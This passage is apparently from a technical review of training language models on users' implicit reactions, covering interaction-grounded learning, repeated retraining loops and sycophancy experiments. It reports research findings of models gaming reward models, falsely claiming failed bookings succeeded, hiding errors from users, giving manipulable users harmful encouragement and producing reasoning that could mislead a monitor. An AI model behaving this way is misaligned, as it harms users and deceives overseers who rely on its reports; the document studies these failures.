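*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes the consistency condition by letting the reaction depend on the action as well as the reward. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the reaction depend on the user. One person may click on things they enjoy and another on things that annoy them, but each must show enjoyment or annoyance in the same way across all content.

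The IGL-P method trains a model to predict which item the system showed, given the user and their reaction. Suppose the system shows each of ten pictures 10% of the time. If a certain user's click raises the probability that the picture was a beach scene to 50%, the click is evidence of how that user felt. IGL-P treats a reaction as meaningful when it more than doubles the probability of the item shown. This threshold rests on the assumption that users are indifferent more than half the time when the system chooses items at random. Under that assumption, a reaction of indifference can at most double an item's probability.

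A rare reaction may also mean strong dislike. An earlier version of the method recognised only two states, satisfied or not, and sometimes learned to choose actions that drew dislikes. Maghakian and colleagues therefore added a third state for indifference and specified that one signal, such as a dislike, was definitely negative. This means the method needs a little labelled information.

They tested both versions on data from millions of interactions with a Microsoft service that recommends images, which already used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. Compared with that system, the two-state version increased dislikes by 34%. The three-state version increased both clicks and dislikes by 7%, but the 95% interval for dislikes ran from −25% to +27%. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* describes this as outperforming the hand-designed reward, whereas the paper's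 own table lists the two as equivalent. Matching the hand-designed reward would still save engineers the work of designing one. In another comparison, the three-state version received 8% fewer dislikes than a reference system, while a system trained on clicks received 31% more.

Maghakian and colleagues also simulated readers of five news outlets' Facebook pages, using the angry reaction as the known negative signal. IGL-P served all five groups about equally well, while a system that rewarded comments increased dissatisfaction in three of them. The researchers had estimated the simulated readers' satisfaction partly from the same kinds of reactions, so the test provides little evidence about whether the method finds what readers value.

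*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gives the first mathematical guarantees for reactions that differ between users, but only for single actions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends these guarantees to several steps followed by one reaction, as in a conversation where the user responds only to the final answer. It proves that over T conversations, the total reward lost compared with the best policy grows roughly as T^(3/4) at most. The bound on the average loss per conversation therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many conversations.

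The developer must still supply one reward value, because when a conversation reaches a point where every possible answer is equally good or equally bad, users' reactions cannot show which. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest a reward of 0 when a chatbot is stuck on "I don't know". They also assume that a reaction, read in context, shows exactly whether the user was satisfied. This assumption fails when both satisfied and dissatisfied users leave without responding.

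## What happens over many rounds of updates

Unlike a model trained once on a fixed set of reactions, a deployed assistant that is retrained repeatedly produces the conversations its next version learns from. A misread reaction can therefore affect later rounds of training too. If users' thanks teach the assistant to end recipes with a warm goodbye, the next round of conversations will contain more goodbyes, giving users more chances to thank the assistant after one.

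Suppose that in each round the model learns to imitate only the attempts that some judge accepted. As before, f and n are the false-positive and false-negative rates, but n now includes successes that drew no reaction. If the new model produces successes and failures in the same proportions as the accepted attempts, then

new odds of success = (1 − n) / f × old odds of success

If a model succeeds 20% of the time and the judge accepts half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, the success rate rises to 56% after one round and 86% after two. If the judge instead accepts a tenth of the successes and a fifth of the failures, the rate falls to 11% and then 6%. The odds of success rise exactly when the signal retention, 1 − f − n, is positive. This is the same threshold as for a single policy-gradient update, but the effect compounds with each round. Real training moves a model only part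 of the way in each round, and the judge's error rates change as the model's behaviour changes.

### Rounds of learning with real people

In an early example, *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) repeatedly retrained the chatbots in an online role-playing game to imitate what some 13,000 players had written. The training used no rewards. Better chatbots kept players in the game longer, so each improvement brought in more data.

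Three later studies, all from the same group at Cornell University, used both rewards and paid online workers. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) had a model write instructions for a person in a card-collecting game. They scored each instruction by what the person then did and by the answers to two yes-or-no questions, so the signal was partly explicit. In a shorter test, a version that didn't use the answers completed about as many tasks.

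*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) reversed the roles. People wrote the instructions and pressed a positive or negative button as they watched the model carry them out. About 63% of the model's actions received this explicit feedback, and Suhr and Artzi estimated that 7% of the resulting rewards were wrong.

In the third study, *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), the signal was fully implicit. People described abstract shapes, and a model tried to pick them out from a set of ten over several turns. A frozen copy of the original model read each follow-up message, such as "try again", and scored the preceding action. Human annotators judged over 90% of the reactions it scored as positive to be positive or neutral.

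People may also get better at working with a model, which would raise its score even if the model never changed. All three teams tested for this by bringing back the first version of the model at the end.

| Study | Rounds | Success rate, first round | Success rate, last round | First version, brought back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kojima and colleagues | 14 | 44.7% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| Suhr and Artzi | 11 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 70.4% |
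| Chen and colleagues | 6 | 31% | 82% | 33% |

Users' adaptation explains about a fifth of the gain in Suhr and Artzi's study and almost none of it in the other two. These results are good evidence that repeated updates from people's reactions can improve a model. But each model learned one narrow game, and the players could see what the model had done.

When policy-gradient training reuses data from earlier rounds, an old failure with a negative reward can dominate training, because the logarithm of an action's probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. All three teams therefore multiplied each negative example's update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the model took it. If the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04, the example counts a tenth as much.

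The studies had different results on whether using negative reactions helps. Suhr and Artzi's system reached 81.0% accuracy in the fourth round with negative reactions and 76.8% without them. Chen and colleagues got their best results by imitating only the actions that drew positive reactions. In their experiments, REINFORCE with a reward of −0.1 for negative reactions did worse, and a model trained with one version of KTO deteriorated during training and began to produce invalid commands.

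The number of possible actions may explain the difference. Suhr and Artzi's model chose among five moves, so ruling one out was informative. Chen and colleagues, whose model could choose any combination of ten shapes, point out that a negative reward rules out one choice without showing which is right.

Even a successful loop can narrow a model's behaviour. Kojima and colleagues found that their model's vocabulary shrank over the 14 rounds. They suggest this happened because the training data contained more and more of the model's own sentences, which reinforced its word choices. The share of instructions that were faulty fell from 68.5% to 26.8%, but the share that left out necessary details rose slightly, from about 5% to 7%. People may have made up for a missing landmark by searching for the card, in which case the model was rewarded for a poor instruction.

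### Fifteen versions of Meta's social chatbots

A larger and more recent example is the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of it, eight of them deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Seven of those eight increased users' engagement in week-long comparisons with the version then in use.

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, its win rate against the previous version, as scored by the reward model, was 70.7%, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, its win rate was only 43.7%. Once deployed, it reduced engagement per active user by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that version 12 had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

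A reward model can become less accurate as the chatbot and its conversations change. One trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 chose the preferred answer 61% of the time in live test chats from September but only 51% of the time in those from December, which is close to guessing. Training it on the newer comparisons as well raised its accuracy on the December chats to about 67%.

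Fresh conversations also helped in training the policy. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on prompts from conversations with its latest version or with older ones, and the fresh prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user. Cursor applies the same idea on a much shorter timescale, with a five-hour cycle.

But old habits can return through the conversations that the policy continues. In one experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. The policy's average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the policy imitated earlier turns in the conversations.

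The main reward in this system came from paid annotators. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' behaviour, but they used the predictions only to help choose examples for supervised training, not directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Thumbs-up reactions, like the hearts that Han and colleagues studied, tended to come at the end of a conversation and seldom followed a useful clarifying question.

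### A small model that learns every night

Meta's staff could detect a bad version by comparing it with the previous one. In *Learning through Discernment*, the engineer Sirisilp Kongsilp studied what happens when a model keeps updating and nobody checks the result. The study followed 127 simulated "lives" of two small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The lives lasted from two weeks to a year.

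Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge decided which attempts would become lessons, and each night the software trained a small set of added weights on the new lessons and some from recent days. It used supervised learning, which makes accepted attempts more probable. In the shopping experiments, the model could retry a rejected attempt once, unless the judge was the true outcome. An accepted retry became a lesson, and the software also paired it with the failed attempt for DPO.

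None of these experiments used policy-gradient training, but imitating a fresh, accepted attempt pushes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for accepted attempts and 0 for all others. Both methods therefore reinforce failed attempts that the judge wrongly accepts. The speed of decline is less likely to carry over to policy-gradient training, because the nightly training repeated old lessons and a policy-gradient method could also penalise failures.

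Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the 0.6B model had to find and buy a requested product. Its score, from 0 to 100, was the average match between purchase and request on 50 test tasks. The score started at 13, mainly because the model bought something in only 19% of the tasks. With the true outcome as judge, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. By day 14 the model bought something in 99% of the tasks, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before, so nearly all of what it learned was how to finish a purchase.

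When the model judged its own attempts, its average score rose to 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. Showing it the user's words did not help, as those lives averaged 45 on day 7 and 23 on day 14. In a separate test, five lives in which the model saw the user's words lasted a year. They peaked at about 52 in the first week and ended at 5, while a life judged by the true outcome ended at 61. Three ways of protecting earlier learning from being overwritten did not stop the decline.

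The cause of the decline is uncertain. Failures made up between 17% and 47% of the lessons in self-judged lives, but the lives with the most failed lessons were not clearly the worst. The extra retries and DPO training may also have contributed.

### Polite reactions to failure

Kongsilp then replaced self-judgement with a separate reader, a frozen 0.6B model that was given the user's request, words and next move but not the assistant's work. Kongsilp tested three versions of this reader. The first was trained on the satisfaction labels that Peng and colleagues created for WildReward, and the second on the judgements of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The third scored a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result.

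| | First reader | Second reader | Third reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rejections read as approval in held-out data | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3%, counting unclear reactions |
| Give-ups and polite complaints read as success | not tested | 15.8% | 1.0% |
| Plain acceptances read as approval | not tested | 70% | 59% |
| Simulated shopper | plain-spoken | realistic | realistic |
| Scores of five lives on day 14 | 6 and 34–59 | three at 0–3, 55 and 57 | 0 and 53–60 |

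The first reader's shopper either said nothing or used a fixed sentence for each outcome, so its reactions were easy to interpret. The realistic shopper could also be vague, settle for a poor product or give up politely. One asked for men's loafers in size 6.5, and when the model bought nothing, the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second reader gave this the top score with 92% confidence, and the model then trained on the failed attempt.

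In three of the five lives with the second reader, the model learned from one, two or three such give-ups on the first night. Its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. A model that has learned not to buy anything produces almost no successes to learn from, so later training cannot easily correct it.

The second reader's error rate of 2.9% on held-out data had looked safe, but a new model fails often, and politely disappointed users are especially easy to misread. If the model fails to buy anything in 24 of its first 30 tasks, about 12 shoppers give up. With an error rate of 15.8% on these give-ups, the second reader would accept about two of them as successes on the first day. With the third reader's rate of 1.0%, it would take about eight days to accept one if the model stayed at that skill level. One of the five lives with the third reader did learn from a give-up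 on the first night and collapsed.

Even larger models have trouble recognizing polite dissatisfaction. When Qwen3-32B classified reactions it had written to be sarcastic or politely unhappy, it labeled about half of them as approval.

The third reader improved partly because it was built in response to this test. Kongsilp designed the realistic shopper, saw the second reader fail, and then built the third. The third reader's labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers reply. The fall from 15.8% to 1.0% shows that a reader can learn to handle a known problem, but real users may be polite in ways that neither the shopper nor the guide included.

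### Few lessons and a slow decline

Abstaining on unclear reactions left the model with much less to learn from. The four surviving lives with the third reader got about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 when attempts were judged by the true outcome, and they learned from only 10% to 13% of their good attempts. On day 14 they still scored 53 to 60, against an average of 63 with the true outcome. Their scores then fell to 36 to 44 by day 30 and 9 to 22 by day 60, about the level of self-judging. The lives judged by the true outcome were still at 62 on day 60.

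Failures made up only 2% to 10% of these four lives' lessons, so misread reactions are unlikely to be the only cause. Repeated training on the same lessons is one possible cause. Each night's training included the 150 most recent examples, which contained 40 or 50 shopping lessons. At 20 lessons a day, a lesson drops out after about two days, but at two a day the model keeps training on it for about three weeks. Another possible cause is the DPO training, which the lives judged by the true outcome did not have.

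Kongsilp doubts that a shortage of lessons alone explains the decline, because lives with the first reader had even fewer lessons and kept their gains until they ended on day 14. But the third reader's lives had not declined by day 14 either. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would test the explanation directly, but the study did not do this.

Chen and colleagues faced the same trade-off with real people. Their data was slightly cleaner when their reader could label a reaction neutral, but they found that having more data with a few more errors worked better. Their model already succeeded in 31% of games at the start, and each round added about 2,400 turns, so one bad example mattered much less than it did on a first night with only a few examples.

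### The first night

Across 97 shopping lives, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81, or −0.61 without the lives judged by the true outcome). This is partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can produce only failures, so a high share of failed lessons can be a result of the collapse as well as its cause.

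The first night gives stronger evidence because every life began at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. The other thirteen all ended at 6 or above, and the one that ended at 6 had never learned from anything.

The pattern also holds among the ten lives that used the second reader. Five of them collapsed, all after a failed lesson on the first night. Kongsilp did not assign failed lessons at random, but they came before the collapses and likely caused them. A developer could reduce this risk by waiting for more lessons before the first update. In a variant that waited for five lessons, two of five lives still collapsed, compared with three of five before the change.

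### Customers who cannot see the outcome

The shopper always knew whether the purchase was right. To remove this advantage, Kongsilp moved the third reader to τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark Zhao and colleagues used. The language model Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, who could see the conversation but not the database, and so couldn't check whether the agent had made a booking. Each model served 30 airline and retail customers a day for 30 days, with three lives per judge.

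Only 20% of the conversations that the reader accepted had succeeded. In the other 80%, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. In one, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent did not complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that this was all they needed. The reader scored this conversation 100 with 99% confidence. It had interpreted the customer's reaction correctly, but the customer was wrong about the outcome. No reader can detect a failure from the reaction of a user who is unaware of it.

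The table gives the share of test tasks completed on day 0 and day 30. The agents never practised the telecom tasks.

| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| 1.7B, third reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| 0.6B, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 21% → 13% |
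| 0.6B, third reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 21% → 15% |

The judges differ most clearly on airline tasks with the 1.7B model. In airline conversations recorded before training, the reader accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. By the formula at the start of this section, one full round at those rates would cut a success rate of 25% to about 6%. Part of the reason the reader accepted more failures than successes is probably that some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request, and customers seldom thank an agent warmly for refusing. In retail, the reader accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures, which should have been good enough to learn from, but the 1.7B model did not improve there either.

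These results come from small samples. One airline task is worth five percentage points, and Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points as noise. With only three lives per judge, the overall gap between 4% and 13% for the 1.7B model could be due to chance. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a model that did not train. The customer was again simulated, though Kongsilp had not designed this one.

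Training on true outcomes also lowered the overall scores, although every lesson was correct. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the models already succeeded most often. The 1.7B model got somewhat better at those tasks, but both models lost much of their ability at telecom tasks, which no lesson covered. Learning only from successes gives a model the most practice at what it already does well. Kongsilp suggests balancing the repeated lessons across skills, but has not yet tested whether this prevents the loss.

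## When pleasing users and helping them come apart

The customer who thanked an airline agent for cancellations it had not completed was pleased but not helped. Approval is how favourably a user reacts to an answer, and benefit is how much better off the answer leaves them, judged in hindsight. A developer who trains on reactions uses approval as a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for benefit. People usually like answers that work, so approval and benefit often rise together early in training, but further training on approval can lower benefit again.

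### How training can pass the best point

For a single request, the share of each kind of answer is the probability that the policy gives that kind of answer. In a simple model of the update, a share changes at a rate equal to the share times the answer's advantage, which is its approval minus the policy's average approval. The natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of each step by how much the probabilities change, follows this rule exactly. Plain REINFORCE weights the answers somewhat differently.

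Multiplying each answer's change in share by its benefit and adding up gives

rate of change of benefit = sum of share × benefit × (approval − average approval)

The right-hand side is the covariance of benefit and approval under the current policy. It is positive when answers that users like more than average also tend to help them more than average.

Suppose the policy can give a plain correct answer, a flattering wrong one or a useless one. Only the correct answer benefits the user, and its benefit is 1. Users approve of the correct answer 60% of the time, the flattering one 80% and the useless one 10%. The table shows each answer's share of the policy's responses as training proceeds, with time in arbitrary units.

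| Time | Correct | Flattering but wrong | Useless | Average approval | Covariance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.36 | +0.11 |
| 4.6 | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 6.7 | 68% | 29% | 3% | 0.64 | −0.03 |
| 12 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.71 | −0.05 |

At the start, approval varies mostly between useless answers and correct ones, so training on approval helps. Once the useless answers are nearly gone, it varies mostly between correct answers and flattering ones. Benefit peaks when average approval reaches 0.6, because from then on a correct answer gets less approval than average and training makes it rarer. By the last row, users approve twice as often as at the start but get correct answers no more often.

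Approval rises the whole time, so the reactions alone do not show when benefit has peaked. The undeserved approval depends on the answer, as it did with the charming apology, but here the first updates still increase benefit. A high correlation between approval and benefit in an early version is therefore weak evidence that the two will correlate in a later version.

Approval and benefit also have to covary among answers to the same request. People with easy questions may be both happier and better served, which would make approval and benefit correlate in the logs. That correlation doesn't show which answer to a given question is better.

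### What different signals reward

Developers decide which reaction counts as approval. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several possible signals of approval using 3.1 million messages that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot sent to members of the public in 2022 and early 2023. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether the user's next message would show it. They then had BlenderBot generate 20 candidate replies and used the classifier to choose one. This method doesn't change the model's weights, but it favours the same replies that training on the signal would.

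Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model labelled the behaviour in the replies. The second column of the table shows the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| Signal | Net wins | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (ordinary replies) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
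| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive sentiment, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people respond when provoked. Selecting for long replies won the most comparisons but also made the chatbot unfriendly more often. The joy signal halved the share of controversial messages, although Pang and colleagues warn that this could also discourage conversations about serious matters, such as injustice. The extra questions are harder to attribute to the signals, because picking the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability also raised their share, to 43%.

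A robot in a Japanese shopping mall provided a test with live reactions. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026), in *What you reward is what you learn*, gave a small robot guide six ways of speaking: slow, normal or fast, with either concise or detailed answers. The robot used Thompson sampling, a method that chooses an option more often the more likely it is to be the best. It had 467 to 480 conversations under each of three rewards:

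- **Rating:** the visitor, when asked, rated the conversation at least 6 out of 7.
- **Closing:** the conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye.
- **Length:** the conversation lasted at least two turns.

The researchers watched by video and scored the closings and length themselves. With ratings as the reward, the robot spoke at normal speed about 70% of the time. Rewarding a proper closing led it to give concise answers, most often at normal speed. Rewarding length led it mainly to speak either slowly and concisely or quickly and in detail.

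Song and colleagues conclude that the definition of success determines which style the robot learns, but results in their appendix weaken this conclusion. In another 450 conversations, the robot used all six styles about equally often, and the two fast styles scored highest on all three measures. Most of those conversations took place on holidays and most of the others on weekdays, so the visitors differed. Thompson sampling also nearly stopped using some styles after a few failures. Under the closing reward, fast and detailed speech failed in all 8 attempts, but it succeeded in 35 of 74 conversations when the robot used the styles about equally. Different visitors and early bad luck may therefore explain some of the differences between the learned styles.

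### Behaviour aimed at users who can be manipulated

Stronger training can teach a model to influence the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. Each round applied KTO, which Liu and colleagues also used in one of their comparisons, to conversations with the latest version of the model. The original model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test conversations.

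In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and it learned to encourage them because they approved when it did. In another, the assistant tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In a third, users asked whether to try something harmful, and the assistant learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions. These habits appeared within a few rounds.

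The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while still giving the others sound advice. It could identify them from background information about each user's character, which might imply that they depended heavily on the chatbot. The targeting persisted in versions that did not explicitly describe these users as gullible.

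The covariance argument explains why such a small minority is enough. A policy can answer differently in different situations, so training shapes its answers to each recognisable group according to what that group approves of. If benefit rises by 0.05 for 98% of users and falls by 0.5 for the other 2%, the average still rises by 0.039, and a developer who looks only at the average would see an improvement.

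Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety data into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the mix. They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. At Cursor, Composer similarly evaded penalties by switching to behaviour they didn't cover.

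The harmful models often scored about the same as the original model on public tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the therapist model safer. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that accepted this reasoning could also have missed the problem.

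The users were simulated, and the researchers chose what these users would reward. The experiments therefore show that a model can find and exploit such people if they exist, but don't measure how many there are. The models are also old and small by current standards, though larger Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour. Training on conversations of up to ten turns caused no more harm than training on one or two, but the researchers attribute this to unstable training.

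Real votes show a related pattern. *Who's in Charge?* examined conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The paper also describes people who sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then came back to say they regretted it. A vote they cast before sending the message could not reflect that regret.

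### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. On 27 April, OpenAI added instructions to restrain it, and the next day began restoring the previous version.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the effect of its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thinks the votes probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

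The votes were explicit feedback, so the episode is only indirect evidence about implicit reactions. OpenAI also did not report the effect of the votes alone. Its explanation is plausible, because changing the balance of two rewards can reverse a preference. Suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 0.3 on the primary reward and loses by 0.4 on votes. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on votes, the frank answer scores 0.16 higher overall, but with equal weights it scores 0.05 lower.

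Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. The small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. An A/B test based on users' votes and preferences is a poor check on a model trained to win votes, because the test and the training both measure what users like and so miss the same problems.

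### Do people prefer flattering assistants?

Experiments in 2026 compared sycophantic (flattering) assistants with other versions. In one of them, described in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

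People whose assistant endorsed their behaviour rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the answers about 9% higher, trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

Nobody had established who was at fault in these conflicts, so people who became more convinced they were right were not always mistaken. Two further experiments with 1,605 people therefore used invented situations based on posts whose writers an online community had judged to be in the wrong. The effects were larger in these experiments. A warm, human-like style did not change the effect on people's judgement, so making the assistant sound neutral would probably not remove the harm.

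Cheng and colleagues had no neutral assistant for comparison, so people may simply have disliked being criticised. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral assistant that gave several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Their study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters with an assigned assistant every other day, and the rest had no assistant. After each session, people who used the flattering assistant rated it higher for helpfulness and for how well it understood them than people who used the neutral one rated theirs.

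Over the same three weeks, users of the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. These users did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

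Flattery does not always raise approval, however. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering, and without such instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model ended with the right one 81.9% of the time when told to be objective, 59.6% without such instructions and 8.7% when told to be very flattering.

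The researchers then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The objective version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. But neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already often agreed with users.

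If extra flattery earns no extra approval, training on approval is unlikely to increase flattery. It could still make a model less frank, since the objective version was the least popular. But the experiment had about 50 people for each version, so it could have missed modest differences. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its honesty, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

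In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the assistant's feedback. The quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions of the assistant, possibly because the task was easy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tested a harder task, debugging machine-learning programs, and found that a highly flattering assistant led novices to rely on it too much and perform poorly. Most did not notice the flattery, so they were unlikely to complain about it.

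### Users who see only part of the result

Flattery works on people who could, in principle, judge the answer. Users may also approve of a failure because they cannot see what the assistant did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees only some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and gives feedback based on the value they expect the assistant's work to have. Training on this feedback then raises the average apparent value of the work instead of its true value.

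For any policy, the gap between the two is

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation

Let A be the policy with the highest apparent value and B the one with the highest true value, and suppose that neither is best on both measures. A looks better than B but is actually worse, so apparent value minus true value is larger for A. A must therefore cause more overestimation than B, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, which means spending effort on proving that the work is good at the expense of the work itself. The result assumes that the same events always look the same to the user, but not that the assistant intends to deceive.

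One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and one with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. If installations work half the time, showing errors has a true value of 0.5 points on average, and hiding them has a true value of 0.

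When the log shows nothing, the user thinks there is a probability h that the assistant hid an error and otherwise assumes that it never tried. The user therefore estimates an expected loss of 6h when the log shows nothing, and values the policy of hiding errors at 3 − 3h, which is more than 0.5 unless h is above 83%. So even a user who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden error would reward the assistant for hiding errors.

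Making the user more suspicious of silence does not fully solve the problem. In another example, a successful installation produces no message unless the assistant prints a long log, which the user dislikes reading. If the user is too suspicious of silence, the assistant learns to print the log every time.

The problem would disappear if users knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from what they saw. If an assistant always hid errors, its users would then know that something had failed whenever it said nothing. But each update can change the assistant's behaviour, and users may need many conversations to notice.

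Lang and colleagues also tried correcting for the user's beliefs when calculating rewards. In four small simulated cases, the usual method never found the best behaviour, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not contain enough information to identify the right answer. The correction also requires the developer to know what users believe about things they cannot see.

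### Why use reactions at all?

These problems don't show that developers should ignore users. Pang and colleagues point out that real users' conversations resemble future use more closely than any data a developer could commission. Users also know things that hired raters have to guess. A rater can check whether a recipe has been rescaled correctly, but may not know that one guest can't eat nuts or that the oven is small. If a user repeats a request in irritation, the answer may not have met their needs, even if it looked fine to a rater.

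Some of what users approve of, such as being treated with respect, is also good for them. A person who feels insulted may ignore good advice, so the low respect ratings for the objective assistant in Naveed and Fain's experiment suggest a real fault, even if its facts were better. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people's values are personal, and that an assistant can also disempower people by substituting its own judgement for theirs, however well meant. An outside judge who overrules users' reactions could disempower them in the same way.

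Hired raters can be fooled as well, and Williams and colleagues expect training on raters' judgements to produce similar behaviour. The important difference is that users reveal a great deal in conversation, which lets a model adapt to their individual weaknesses. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it cannot adapt to that person in the same way.

In the GPT-4o episode, user feedback was unsafe as a reward but still helped OpenAI notice the problem. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including what users said, and concluded within about two days that something was wrong.

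### Checking outcomes separately

The most direct safeguard is a second reward based on actual outcomes. In the example with three kinds of answer, the flattering answer gets 0.2 more approval than the correct one, so any bonus above 0.2 for a verified correct answer makes the correct answer the best choice. The developer can instead check a random tenth of the answers and give a bonus above 2 to the correct ones. This has the same effect on average, but the larger, rarer rewards make the updates noisier.

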